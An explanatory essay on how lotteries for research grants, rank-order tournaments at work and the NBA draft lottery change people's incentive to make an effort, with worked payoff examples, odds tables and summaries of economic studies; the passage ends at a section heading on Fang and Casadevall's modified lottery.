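# Selection by Lottery and the Incentive to Make an Effort

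## How a lottery changes what an applicant gains from effort

Selection by lottery means filling some or all of the available places by drawing lots among the candidates. Many research funders now award some of their grants this way. Medical schools in the Netherlands have filled places by lottery, and the National Basketball Association in the United States uses a lottery to decide which teams pick first among new players. Most funders and schools judge merit before they draw, so a strong candidate still has a better chance than a weak one, but the advantage is smaller than under a strict ranking.

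The worry about incentives comes from that smaller advantage. People prepare for a selection because preparation raises their chance of winning, so they may prepare less if it raises that chance by less. The opinion piece *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* calls it a "highly convincing" concern that applicants to a lottery would develop their project ideas less thoroughly. Whether they would, and whether it matters, depends on how the draw is designed and what the preparation was useful for.

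### Why institutions draw lots

Funders usually turn to lotteries because reviewers cannot rank the applications near the funding cutoff. Reviewers can mostly tell a strong proposal from a poor one, but a funder with little money has to reject some of the good ones. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, report that studies of proposals just above and just below the cutoff often find no difference in quality. They date the modern debate to 1998, when the science journalist Daniel Greenberg proposed dropping review panels and drawing among all qualified applicants. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a milder version, closer to what funders have since done, in which reviewers pick out the meritorious proposals and a draw decides which of those get the money.

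Reviewing is also expensive. By Fang and Casadevall's figures, the US National Institutes of Health used more than 24,000 scientists to review about 75,000 applications, and the office that runs the panels had a budget of $110 million a year. With a draw, panels at least don't have to argue over near-identical scores. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, quote Britain's Metascience Unit, which expects panellists to "agree to disagree" and leave the rest to chance. CoARA, a coalition that works on reforming research assessment, also lists reviewer fatigue first among the objectives in its guide *Assessment lotteries* (2026).

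The remaining reason is bias. The risk of it is particularly high once scientific arguments for or against an application no longer convince anyone, according to *The experimental research funders handbook*, a guide from the Research on Research Institute. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, noticed that women and young researchers reached the shortlist of its Experiment! scheme but rarely won, and it suspected that they had less practice writing proposals. A draw ignores such differences, but only among applications that have already passed review.

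### The designs

Four designs cover most of the cases.

- In a proposal competition, a term from Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, reviewers rank the applications and the funder pays for the highest until the money runs out.
- In a pure lottery, every eligible applicant has the same chance, whatever the quality of the application. Feliciani and colleagues knew of no funder that had ever run one.
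- In a threshold lottery, reviewers decide which applications are good enough, and the funder draws among those and rejects the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy have used this design.
- In a tiered lottery, the top group wins outright, a middle group enters a draw and the bottom group gets nothing. The Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund have used it.

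Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, rank proposals as usual and draw lots only to break ties at the funding line, which leaves the competition almost unchanged. In a weighted lottery, better-rated applicants have a higher chance of being drawn. Feliciani and colleagues found no research funder that had weighted its draw, but Dutch medical schools have done so. The draw chance is the probability that an application wins once it has entered the draw.

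### What an extra hour is worth

Take an applicant who has to decide how much effort, *e*, to put into an application. The award is worth *V* to her, and the effort costs *c*(*e*). Her chance of winning depends on the quality of the application, and the line that relates the two is the success curve. Since effort raises quality, one can write the chance as *p*(*e*). She chooses *e* to make

*V*·*p*(*e*) − *c*(*e*)

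as large as possible. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, starts from the same payoff to study admissions and grants, and Gross and Bergstrom use a version of it in their contest model of research funding.

One more hour of work raises an applicant's expected prize by *V*·*p*′(*e*), the marginal return to effort. Here *p*′(*e*) is the slope of the curve, or how much a little more effort raises her chance of winning. The hour also has a marginal cost, *c*′(*e*). She keeps working while the return exceeds the cost. In the usual case, where each further hour adds less or has a higher cost, she stops where *V*·*p*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*). Suppose the award is worth 400 hours of her time. An hour that raises her chance by half a percentage point has an expected return of 2 hours, so she works it. Once a further hour adds only a quarter of a point, its expected return only equals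 the hour she spends, and she stops.

In a pure lottery the success curve is flat, so *p*′(*e*) is zero and the applicant does only the minimum that makes her eligible. Raising the value of the award does not increase her effort, because the gain from extra effort is that value multiplied by *p*′(*e*), which is still zero.

A threshold lottery is less drastic. If *s*(*e*) is the chance that reviewers pass the application and *d* is the chance of being drawn, the chance of winning is *d*·*s*(*e*). It rises with effort at the rate *d*·*s*′(*e*), so the draw scales down every gain from effort by the same factor. The pass mark is also lower than the funding line of a competition with the same budget, since more applications have to pass than the funder can pay for. Gross and Bergstrom expect applicants to invest less both because the bar is lower and because clearing it earns only a chance of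 funding.

### A worked example

Suppose an applicant can write a careful proposal in 100 hours or a thin one in 20, the award is worth 400 hours to her, and other applicants' behaviour stays fixed. In a proposal competition, the careful proposal wins 40% of the time and the thin one 10%. Her expected net gain is 0.40 × 400 − 100 = 60 hours from the careful proposal and 0.10 × 400 − 20 = 20 hours from the thin one, so she gains more by writing the careful one. For the threshold lottery, suppose reviewers pass the careful proposal 80% of the time and the thin one 20%.

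| Design | Chance, careful | Chance, thin | Net gain, careful | Net gain, thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal competition | 40% | 10% | 60 | 20 |
| Pure lottery, 20% chance for all | 20% | 20% | −20 | 60 |
| Threshold lottery, draw chance 50% | 40% | 10% | 60 | 20 |
| Threshold lottery, draw chance 30% | 24% | 6% | −4 | 4 |

A careful application takes 80 extra hours, worth a fifth of the award, so the effort is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. It raises that chance by 30 points in the competition and not at all in the pure lottery. In the threshold lottery, care raises the chance of passing review by 60 points, but the applicant must then also win the draw. Her overall chance therefore rises by 30 points if the draw chance is 50% and by 18 if it is 30%. Care is worthwhile only if the draw chance is above one third. At 50% her odds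 are the same as in the competition, so a draw does not by itself weaken her incentive.

A tiered lottery can restore the reward for care without more money. In an example with 100 applicants, half write careful proposals and half write thin ones. In the threshold lottery, 40 careful and 10 thin proposals enter the draw, each with a 30% chance, which means 15 awards. If the funder instead gives 10 of those awards outright to the best proposals, all of them careful, five awards remain for the other 40 proposals in the draw. Each of these has a 12.5% chance, down from 30%. A careful proposal now wins outright 20% of the time and through the draw another 7.5%, for a net gain of 10 hours. A thin one wins 2.5% of the time, for a net loss of 10 hours. The careful proposal therefore comes out 20 hours ahead of the thin one, whereas in the threshold lottery it was 8 hours behind.

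The tiers make the curve uneven, however. A better score changes nothing within the middle group, but the chance jumps at the border of a group. Goldberg and colleagues applied existing lottery designs to review scores from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, and found that a one-point change in a single review could move an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. If an award is worth 400 hours, a jump of 0.3 is worth 120 hours. Few applicants can tell in advance which side of a border they will land on, so the curve they face when they prepare is smoother than the rule on paper. Goldberg and colleagues would remove the jumps with a weighted lottery in which the chance rises in a straight line with the score between a floor and a ceiling.

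### Applying, preparing and polishing

A lottery affects each of several choices that the example treats as a single effort. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, distinguish the decision to apply, investment in the quality of the proposal, and effort to make it persuasive.

People self-select by comparing their expected chance with the effort of applying. A researcher with a weak idea and a 2% chance in a competition would lose 12 hours on average even with a thin proposal, so she doesn't apply. In the pure lottery, at 20%, she gains 60 hours on average and applies. So do others like her, and each new entry lowers the chance for everyone. At 20 hours per thin proposal, people have a reason to keep entering until the chance falls to 5%. Evaluation noise, the part of a reviewer's score that does not reflect merit, has a similar effect because it also flattens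 the success curve, as luck does in any tournament. Carnehl and colleagues, drawing on a model by Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani, explain that noisier evaluation brings in more applications and lowers the average merit of those who apply.

*The experimental research funders handbook* records the objection that a lottery could lead applicants to prepare less carefully, and the usual reply that they would probably still write good applications because they know a strict review comes first. A strict review does give them a reason to take care, because thin proposals fail it and, for a given number of awards, letting fewer applications through raises each one's chance in the draw. But in the worked example, the review is equally strict at draw chances of 50% and 30%, and careful preparation is worthwhile only at 50%.

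The effect of a lottery also depends on where applicants stand. Carnehl and colleagues consider a funder that replaces a firm cut-off with random approval near it. Researchers already above the cut-off, who had no reason to improve, now work to avoid the draw. Some far below it, who had given up, make a little effort to get into the draw. Those who used to work just hard enough to pass the cut-off make less effort, because passing it no longer guarantees funding. Total effort can rise or fall, depending on how many people are in each position.

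A lottery's effect on applicants' effort is hard to measure because funders that draw lots have often asked for shorter applications as well. The Volkswagen Foundation's scheme required a three-page outline and a one-page self-assessment, and it had used short forms since its first call, years before the draw began in 2017. A short form cuts preparation time under any selection rule. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* mentions simpler forms alongside the draw when it lists less preparation among the possible savings.

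Improving the project and improving its presentation can both raise a reviewer's score, and a flatter success curve lowers the return on both. Carnehl and colleagues describe models in which applicants spend effort only on looking better than they are. A lottery can be the best rule in these models because it reduces the reward for reaching a very high score. But it also reduces the reward for an applicant who would have run a pilot study, because a lottery cannot lower the return on presentation alone.

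### When less effort is a loss

Productive effort is preparation that improves the project or benefits others, even if the application fails. Wasteful effort only improves the chance of winning. A lottery that discourages preparation saves time for research if that preparation is mostly wasteful. If it is mostly productive, the funder loses useful work that rejected applicants would have done without being paid.

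*Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) shows the trade-off in a small model where identical scientists compete for one award and each one's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. With ten applicants and an award worth 400 hours, each spends 36 hours, so together they use up 360 hours, nine tenths of the award's value. A random award would save all of those hours. Myers then lets effort create some value for society, and competition becomes better than the lottery when each unit of effort creates more value than the scientist gives up to make it. Because identical scientists make equally good winners, the model leaves out the benefit of selecting better ones, and so it overstates the lottery's advantage when effort has no value to society.

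The evidence on which kind of effort dominates is limited. In a 2018 survey that Myers cites, US scientists said that about 38% of the time they spent on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. Myers treats this as a lower bound, because scientists answering a survey about the burden of applications have a reason to play down the benefit. His own data come from 2,640 American professors, who expected to spend about 7 hours a week raising funds. Those who planned more teaching, administration and other duties planned clearly less research, but those who planned more fundraising did not, once he controlled for the money they expected to win. This is consistent with some grant writing being research, but the figures are the professors' own forecasts, and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey.

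Applicants benefit from writing a proposal even if they don't win, which softens the effect of a draw. In their main calculations, Gross and Bergstrom assume, without taking the figure from data, that an applicant recovers a third of her effort because writing sharpens her ideas. In the worked example, this reduces the net effort to about 67 hours for the careful proposal and 13 for the thin one. In the threshold lottery with a 30% draw chance, the careful proposal now yields a net gain worth about 29 hours, against 11 for the thin one. The draw chance above which the careful proposal is the better choice falls from a third to 22%. The pure lottery still favours the thin proposal. Scientists will do work that is fully worth the effort to them, such as a pilot study they would have published anyway, under any rule. The productive work most at risk is the kind whose benefits go largely to other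 people.

Even the effort spent polishing a proposal may help reviewers judge the idea behind it. Gross and Bergstrom assume that a strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea than about a poor one, so applicants' effort helps reviewers tell the ideas apart. If a lottery leads everyone to submit less developed proposals, the reviewers who set the pass mark have less information. How much less depends on whether good writing goes with good ideas, and the Volkswagen Foundation suspected that it did not for its young researchers and women.

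## Luck in markets and at work compared with a drawn lot

One objection to the worry that lotteries discourage effort is that people work hard in careers and markets even though both are full of luck. One person wins a promotion because a rival moved abroad, and a shop fails because the council closed its road. If luck of this kind doesn't stop people from trying, perhaps a drawn lot wouldn't either. Economists have a standard model of competition at work in which they can increase the amount of luck and see how effort changes.

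### A contest that luck helps to decide

Lazear and Rosen (1981) developed the model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* to explain why firms pay by rank. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills can't have tripled overnight. They argue that the president's salary is a prize that makes people work harder in the years before they win it.

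Two workers compete. Each worker's output is *q* = *μ* + *ε*, where *μ* is the average output she achieves through effort and training and *ε* is luck. The worker with the higher output receives the wage *W*₁ and the other receives *W*₂, however narrow the margin. Reaching an average output of *μ* costs *C*(*μ*), and each further unit costs more than the one before.

A worker wins if her lead in *μ* is larger than her rival's lead in luck. Her chance of winning therefore depends on how the difference between the two workers' luck varies, and *g* is the density of that difference. When both choose the same *μ*, one more unit of output raises her chance by *g*(0). She gains the gap between the two wages if she wins, so she keeps adding output until

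(*W*₁ − *W*₂)·*g*(0) = *C*′(*μ*).

This is the earlier rule for the marginal return to effort, with the wage gap as the value of the prize and *g*(0) as the slope of the success curve. The wages affect effort only through the gap, so a firm that raises both by the same amount makes the contest more attractive to enter but does not make anyone in it work harder.

Equally able workers choose the same output, so each wins half the time, as in a coin toss, and Lazear and Rosen call the outcome purely random. But suppose each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation, or spread, of 10 units of output. A worker who chooses to produce 10 units less then cuts her chance of winning from 50% to 24%, whereas in a coin toss it would stay at 50% whatever she did.

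### Turning up the luck

If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, *g*(0) equals 1/(2*σ*√π), or about 0.28/*σ*. Doubling *σ* therefore halves the reward for an extra unit of output. The table starts from a wage gap of $20,000 and uses an assumed cost to the worker of 10*μ*² dollars for an output of *μ*.

| Spread of luck | Wage gap | Rise in chance from one more unit | Value of that rise | Output each worker chooses |
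|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | $20,000 | 2.8 points | $564 | 28 units |
| 20 units | $20,000 | 1.4 points | $282 | 14 units |
| 20 units | $40,000 | 1.4 points | $564 | 28 units |
| 200 units | $20,000 | 0.14 points | $28 | 1.4 units |
| 200 units | $400,000 | 0.14 points | $564 | 28 units |
| Drawn lot | Any | 0 | $0 | The minimum |

When the spread of luck doubles, output falls by half, and doubling the wage gap restores it. A large enough gap works even when luck affects the result much more than effort does, but no gap works when the winner is drawn by lot, because effort then has no effect on the chance of winning.

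Employers have a reason to make this correction. Maloney (1999) explains in *Tournaments*, a set of university lecture notes on the model, that firms widen the gap when luck matters more, and that workers then try as hard as they would with less luck. In Lazear and Rosen's version, competition between firms sets the gap so that the worker's cost of producing the last unit of output equals its value to the firm.

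The correction has limits, because a firm that keeps its average wage the same has to take from the loser whatever it adds for the winner. With a gap of $400,000, the loser's wage is $200,000 below the average, so in most jobs the loser would owe the firm money. Lazear and Rosen describe half the gap as an entrance fee that each worker stakes on the result.

Workers who dislike risk dislike wide gaps between winning and losing pay. Lazear and Rosen calculated the best contest for a risk-averse worker with little other income. When the spread of luck was about a third of normal output, she made 99% of the efficient effort. When it was about three and a half times normal output, she made 57%, compared with 81% under piece pay, which rewards each unit of output. Large amounts of luck therefore reduce effort, and even a firm that sets its wages as well as it can makes up only part of the loss.

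Luck weakens the incentive to make an effort only if it can change which worker ranks higher. A bad year for the whole firm, or a supervisor who marks everyone down, affects both workers equally and so does not change how they compare.

A contest can also have too little luck. If the spread in the example were 5 units, then by the rule each worker should produce 56 units, at a cost of about $31,800, for an even chance of an extra $20,000. Either would do better to produce nothing. But if one did, the other could win with far less output, and the first would then have a reason to compete again. Effort never settles at a stable level, which is why Lazear and Rosen say that contests are feasible "only when chance is a significant factor". The objection is stronger than it first looked, since competition at work partly depends on luck.

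### The first laboratory test

The model assumes that people work out how effort changes their odds. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, tested this by randomly assigning participants to a tournament or to piece pay. Each participant chose a "decision number" from a table of costs and payoffs instead of doing actual work. Higher numbers cost more but offered higher expected earnings. In the tournament, the experimenters added a random number to each choice, and the participant with the higher total in each pair won the larger prize. Both participants paid for the numbers they had chosen.

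Average effort was close to the model's prediction and similar under the two schemes, but choices varied more in the tournaments. A possible reason, based on the model, is that the best choice under piece pay depends only on one's own costs, whereas in a tournament it also depends on the opponent's choice, which participants had to guess. So people did, on average, respond to their odds of winning even when luck affected the result, which supports the objection. But this evidence covers only effort that people pick from a price list, which is much easier to weigh against the odds than weeks of drafting. The comparison was also with piece pay, so it cannot show what the same people would have done in a draw.

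### Hayek and Frank on luck

The economist Friedrich Hayek defended markets without claiming that they reward merit. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982), he calls the market "a game partly of skill and partly of chance". He thought that ability and hard work matter more within a single trade than people usually admit, and that luck does more to decide how one trade fares against another. If he is right, someone who has already chosen a career faces a fairly steep success curve when she decides how hard to work.

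Luck also has a function in Hayek's market. Prices change for reasons that few people foresee, and producers learn from the resulting gains and losses where their work is needed. People try to anticipate these changes because mistakes cost them money, and Hayek thought they would lose that incentive if an authority decided which mistakes to excuse. A drawn lot has no such function. An applicant who loses learns nothing from the draw about her proposal or what to do next, and any guidance has to come from the review.

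Hayek also thought that few things make a person more energetic than the belief that success depends chiefly on her own efforts. He considered this belief partly false but mostly good for society, since other people benefit from the work it inspires. But it also provokes those who are just as able and have failed. He saw a "real dilemma" in how far to teach the young that they will succeed if they really try.

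People decide how hard to work based on how much they believe effort improves their chances. Someone who underrates luck will work harder than the true odds justify, and she will learn little about her mistake from a market or a review panel. A funder that announces a draw tells every applicant that luck will decide part of the result. The same odds could therefore produce less effort in an open draw than in a contest where the luck is hidden, although Hayek gives only his own judgement about how strongly beliefs about luck affect effort.

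In *Being Rich Doesn't Mean You're More Hardworking*, an excerpt from his book *Success and Luck*, the Cornell economist Robert Frank stresses the luck that successful people overlook. He argues that technology lets the best performers serve far larger markets, so small differences in performance decide very large rewards. These rewards attract so many contestants that the winners are almost always talented and hardworking, but rarely the most talented and hardworking.

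He supports this with a simulated contest, described in InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth* (2016). Each contestant receives a random score for skill and another for luck, and skill counts for 98% of the total. The most skilled contestant wins only 22% of the time in a field of 1,000, and only 6% in a field of 100,000. According to Commonweal's review of the book, this happens because the most skilled contestant in a large field is only slightly ahead of several others and is very unlikely to be the luckiest as well.

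The simulation measures who wins, but the incentive to make an effort depends on how much effort changes the odds, and in that respect these contests are unlike a lottery. If skill and luck are both scored out of 100, a leading contestant who lets her skill score drop by 10 points loses 9.8 points of her total, while the best possible luck adds only 2. In a field of thousands, that leaves her almost no chance of winning. Contestants near the top of Frank's contest therefore have a strong reason to keep working, even though skill alone is not enough to win.

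Frank shares some of Hayek's view about useful illusions. According to InvestmentNews' account of his book, success in many fields may require refusing to believe in luck. In *Are you lucky?*, a review of the same book, the social scientist Brian Martin agrees that people who discount luck may try harder, but asks whether hard work is still as worthwhile once they see that they need good luck too.

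### Noisy review and an open draw

Grant applicants already face this kind of luck because, as Martin notes, much depends on who happens to assess a proposal. Review can therefore seem to be a lottery already, and an open draw can seem to change nothing.

How luck in markets and at work compares with a drawn lot in its effect on effort depends on the applications near the cutoff. In *Robust Tournaments* (2025), the incentive comes from near ties, where a little more effort changes an applicant's rank, and its strength depends on the density of the noise at the cutoff. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives the exact condition, which it credits to Drugov and Ryvkin, for one kind of noise to leave more effort than another whatever the number of players and prizes. Its density must be at least as high at every percentile. With normal noise, a larger spread always means less effort.

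This lets us express a draw as an amount of extra noise. The example assumes a large field of equally good applicants, enough money to fund one in ten, and normal evaluation noise with a spread of 10 points. The last column gives the spread of noise at which a proposal competition would reward a better proposal as weakly as the draw does.

| Design | Rise in chance from a proposal one point better | Equivalent noise in a proposal competition |
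|---|---|---|
| Proposal competition | 1.8 points | 10 points |
| Threshold lottery, top fifth enter, draw chance 50% | 1.4 points | 12.5 points |
| Threshold lottery, top half enter, draw chance 20% | 0.8 points | 22 points |
| Pure lottery, draw chance 10% | 0 | No finite amount |

A strict pass mark followed by a draw weakens the incentive about as much as making the reviewers a quarter less precise. A loose pass mark weakens it as much as making them more than twice as noisy. Both are still contests of the kind Lazear and Rosen describe, in which luck reduces the reward for effort without removing it. However noisy the contest, such a draw therefore differs from ordinary market luck only in degree, unless effort has no effect on the chance of winning, as in a pure lottery.

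A funder is less able than an employer to make up for the loss. Suppose 50 applications pass review and the funder has ten awards of $100,000. Each application in the draw is then worth $20,000 on average. If the funder makes five awards of $200,000 instead, each application's chance falls from 20% to 10%, so passing review is still worth $20,000. In the proposal competition in the table, replacing one award for every ten applicants with one twice as large for every twenty would raise the return on a better proposal by about 18%. In a threshold lottery, larger awards strengthen the incentive only if the funder finds more money or passes fewer applications.

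## The NBA draft lottery and the incentive to lose

The National Basketball Association (NBA) draft lottery is closer to a clean experiment than the lotteries of research funders that shorten their application forms at the same time. Since 1985 the league has used a lottery to award much the same prize, first choice of the best new players, and it has changed the odds several times. The league also wants to discourage the effort involved, because a team improves its odds by losing.

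### Why a team might want to lose

Each of the NBA's 30 teams plays 82 games in a regular season, and the best reach the playoffs, which decide the championship. In the annual draft, teams take turns choosing from the new players entering the league, and weak teams choose early so that they can catch up. A team that can no longer reach the playoffs gains little by winning its remaining games and may get a better player by losing them. Fans call losing for this reason "tanking".

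A team can tank by resting its best players, even if no one on the court is trying to lose. In the 2025–26 season the league fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 for holding two top players out of the fourth quarter in two games, one of which the Jazz won, according to WTOP's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery*.

In a chapter of *Essays in Labor Economics* (Williams 2013), Williams and Christopher Walters estimated what the first pick is worth to a team. Because the lottery picks the winner at random with known odds, they could compare winning and losing teams after adjusting for each team's chance of winning. The first pick raised attendance by about 6% over the next five years and seemed to bring a few more wins.

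For these teams, the success curve relates the chance of the first pick to the number of games lost.

### The odds under each rule

From 1966 to 1984, a coin toss between the worst teams in each half of the league decided the first pick. The loser chose second, and the other teams followed in reverse order of their results. A team that finished last in its half therefore had a 50% chance of the first pick, while a team that finished second last had none.

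The NBA announced a lottery in June 1984, according to CBS Sports. In the 1985 draft, each of the seven teams outside the playoffs had the same chance at every pick from first to seventh, so an eliminated team could gain nothing by losing. From 1987, the league drew only the first three picks and gave the remaining teams theirs in reverse order of their records. The last-placed team could choose no later than fourth, so losing had some value again, even though the odds of the first pick were still equal.

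A weighted lottery followed in 1990. The worst of 11 teams had 11 chances out of 66, the next worst had 10, and so on down to one. For the 1994 draft the league raised the worst team's chance from 16.7% to 25%. *The Evolution of Draft Lotteries in Professional Sports*, an article about these changes, is subtitled "Back to Moral Hazard?", after the economists' term for a rule that rewards people for behaviour that harms others. A proposal to flatten the odds failed in 2014 because it needed the support of 23 of the 30 teams and got 17. The league flattened the odds for the 2019 draft and has changed them again for 2027.

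The table gives the chance of the first pick by final position.

| Final position | 1985 | 1990 | 2018 | 2019 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 14.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| 2nd last | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.9% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| 3rd last | 14.3% | 13.6% | 15.6% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| 4th last | 14.3% | 12.1% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| 5th last | 14.3% | 10.6% | 8.8% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
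| 7th last | 14.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| 10th last | In playoffs | 3.0% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.1% |

Finishing last instead of fourth last raised a team's chance of the first pick by about 4.5 percentage points in 1990, 13 in 2018 and only 1.5 in 2019. In 2027 it will lower that chance by 2.7 percentage points.

### Three seasons, three rules

Taylor and Trogdon (2002), in *Losing to win*, tested whether teams already out of playoff contention lost more often than expected for their quality. They compared the 1983–84 season, when the draft used a coin toss, with 1984–85, when it used a lottery with equal odds, and 1989–90, when it used the first weighted lottery. Their model controlled for each game's location, both teams' winning records up to that day, and whether either team had secured a playoff place.

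In 1983–84, eliminated teams were about 2.5 times as likely to lose as teams still in contention. There was no statistically significant difference in 1984–85, but in 1989–90 eliminated teams were about 2.2 times as likely to lose. These ratios must refer to odds, since a team that already loses half its games cannot become 2.5 times as likely to lose. If that team's odds of losing were multiplied by 2.5, it would lose about 71% of its games, and if they were multiplied by 2.2, about 69%.

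The middle season makes it hard to attribute the result to other causes. Eliminated teams may lose because their players are discouraged or because the coach is trying out younger ones, but both reasons also applied in 1984–85. The difference that year was in how much an eliminated team gained by losing. The draft prize was large in both years, with Akeem Olajuwon available in 1984 and Patrick Ewing, another of the most coveted players of the decade, in 1985.

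However, the effect was not proportional to the odds. In 1990, each lower place in the standings added only 1.5 percentage points to a team's chance of the first pick, far less than under the coin toss, yet almost the whole effect returned. One season under each rule is too little data to distinguish an effect of 2.5 from one of 2.2. But even a small gain in the odds could be enough of an incentive, since an eliminated team gives up little by losing.

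### Later tests

In *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited* (2010), Price, Soebbing and colleagues extended the work to every game from 1977 to 2007 and allowed for lasting differences between teams and seasons. They found more deliberate late-season losing in the years when the reward for finishing last was greatest. *Trust the Process*, a student thesis, applied a version of Taylor and Trogdon's model to 2016–17 and 2017–18, the last two seasons under the steep lottery odds, and found similar results.

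Williams and Walters objected that comparing eliminated teams with playoff teams may pick up differences in quality. A team's record is an imperfect measure of its quality, since a team that trades away its best players in February keeps the wins it earned in November. So they compared each eliminated team with itself at different points in the season. Late in a season, some teams can no longer change their place in the draft order, so they have no reason to lose. Between 1968 and 2009, eliminated teams were about 5 percentage points more likely to win once their position was settled. Since 1989 the difference has been more than 10 points.

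This is the most direct evidence of tanking, but it comes from few games, because only three teams in 2007 and two in 2008 had a settled position before their last game. Williams and Walters also treated all the seasons from 1984–85 to 1988–89 as giving teams no reason to lose, although from the 1987 draft onwards a worse record improved a team's pick if it did not get one of the first three.

Their figures are also hard to reconcile with Taylor and Trogdon's. If the average since 1968 is 5 points and the recent figure is above 10, the effect under the coin toss was probably small, but Taylor and Trogdon found their largest effect in a coin-toss season. That season may have been unusual because, according to Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, the press and fans were already watching several teams in an apparent "race for the bottom" to get Olajuwon.

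### What flatter odds did in 2019

From 2019 the three worst teams had equal odds of the first pick, but a worse record among them still gave a better pick on average. The league drew only the first four picks by lottery and assigned the rest by record, worst first, so the last-placed team could pick no later than fifth and the third-last no later than seventh. Based on the published odds, the last-placed team's average pick was 3.7 and the third-last team's was 4.1.

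Two commentators doubted the reform. Paine, in *Say Goodbye To The Old NBA Draft Lottery*, estimated that the worst team's chance of landing an All-Star, a player picked for the league's annual showcase game, would fall only from 34% to 27%. The Ringer (2019) argued that middling teams now had more reason than ever to lose. The odds support The Ringer's claim only for the better teams in the lottery. After the reform, falling from tenth last to ninth last added 1.5 percentage points to a team's chance of the first pick, up from 0.6 before, but falling from fifth last to fourth last added 2 points, down from 3.1.

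Line-ups improved at first. In the second half of 2017–18, the six worst teams chose combinations of players that were further and further from the best available that night, and more so when they played away from their home fans. In 2018–19 this pattern disappeared, even though the next draft offered an exceptional prospect in Zion Williamson. But this compares only one season on each side of the lottery change. The worst teams were also further apart in the standings in 2018–19, so a single loss was less likely to move any of them up the draft order. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026), a review of research on the sport, notes that it is generally difficult to attribute teams' behaviour to changes in the lottery.

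Any improvement was temporary. In 2025–26, with the same flatter odds, five teams won fewer than 18% of their games after the All-Star break in February, more than in any earlier season. One of them, the Jazz, would have risked missing a top-eight pick by winning more.

### The 2027 rules

In May 2026 the league's owners voted 29–1, by ESPN's count, for a new system that covers the next three drafts. The lottery grows from 14 teams to 16, and Hoops Rumors' *NBA's Board of Governors Approves 3-2-1 Lottery Reform Plan* (2026) reports that the draw will settle all 16 picks. The number of balls depends on where a team finishes:

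- The three worst teams get two balls each.
- The other seven teams that miss both the playoffs and the play-in, a short tournament for the last playoff places, get three each.
- The teams that enter the play-in ninth and tenth in each conference get two each.
- The losers of the play-in games between seventh and eighth get one each.

That makes 37 balls, so three of them give an 8.1% chance of the first pick.

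Between fourth last and tenth last, the curve is as flat as it was in 1985. At the very bottom it slopes the other way, though less than the odds of the first pick suggest, because the three worst teams cannot choose later than twelfth while the others can fall to sixteenth. The steep part is now higher in the standings, where, according to theScore's *7 takeaways and questions about NBA lottery reform*, a team that drops from tenth to eleventh in its conference raises its chance of the first pick from 5.4% to 8.1%. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, therefore expects tanking to move up the standings rather than end.

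theScore's counterargument is that a team in tenth place keeps a 5.4% chance and can still play its way into the playoffs. Dropping out makes sense only if the extra 2.7 points, and the better odds of other early picks, are worth more to the team than its shot at the playoffs. For a weak team with one outstanding prospect in view, they could be.

The 2026–27 season is the first under these rules, and no study of it exists yet. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* proposes that researchers calculate how much one more loss on a given date changes the expected value of a team's pick, rather than sort teams into those that tank and those that don't. This change in value is the marginal return to effort. The review also recommends checking whether teams behave differently at places in the standings where the rule creates no jump. Even a careful study will have trouble separating the effects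 of the new odds from those of the league's new power to cut a tanking team's odds or move it down the draft.

### From teams to applicants

Eliminated teams competed normally under the league's 1985 lottery but lost far too often under its 1990 lottery. Knowing that a funder uses a lottery therefore tells us little about incentives unless we also know how the odds vary with quality. Incentives also depend on who is eligible for the lottery. When the league removed the reward for finishing last, it created one for finishing eleventh, much as random approval near a cut-off shifts effort between applicants in Carnehl and colleagues' model.

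An NBA team can aim at a border far more precisely than an applicant can. It sees the standings every day, knows the published odds and faces the same few rivals every year, whereas a researcher may apply to a scheme only once. A funder should therefore expect applicants to respond less precisely than teams do, and probably more slowly.

Teams and applicants also give up different things. An eliminated team that rests a star player in March loses some goodwill and perhaps some ticket sales, whereas a careful proposal takes weeks to write. The gentle slope of the 1990 lottery odds was enough to make teams lose, but the same slope might not persuade anyone to run a pilot study. The basketball studies can't show how steep the odds would need to be for applicants, because they count defeats, which also depend on the opponent, and nobody records the hours that applicants put in.

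Teams' efforts to lose were of no use to the league, whereas a funder that adopts a lottery may lose productive effort. The league did give up help for its weakest teams in 1985, since the best team outside the playoffs was as likely to choose first as the worst. Taylor told Baylor University that the league had potentially sacrificed parity for effort. A funder that ran a pure lottery would make a similar sacrifice without getting more effort in return.

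## The case for a partial lottery in research funding

The NBA redesigned its draw to stop teams from losing on purpose. Some advocates of lotteries in research funding also want to discourage effort, in their case the time researchers spend on proposals, which they think is far too long. They favour a partial lottery, in which reviewers screen the applications before the draw, because it flattens the success curve and so makes extra work on a proposal less rewarding.

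### Fang and Casadevall's modified lottery

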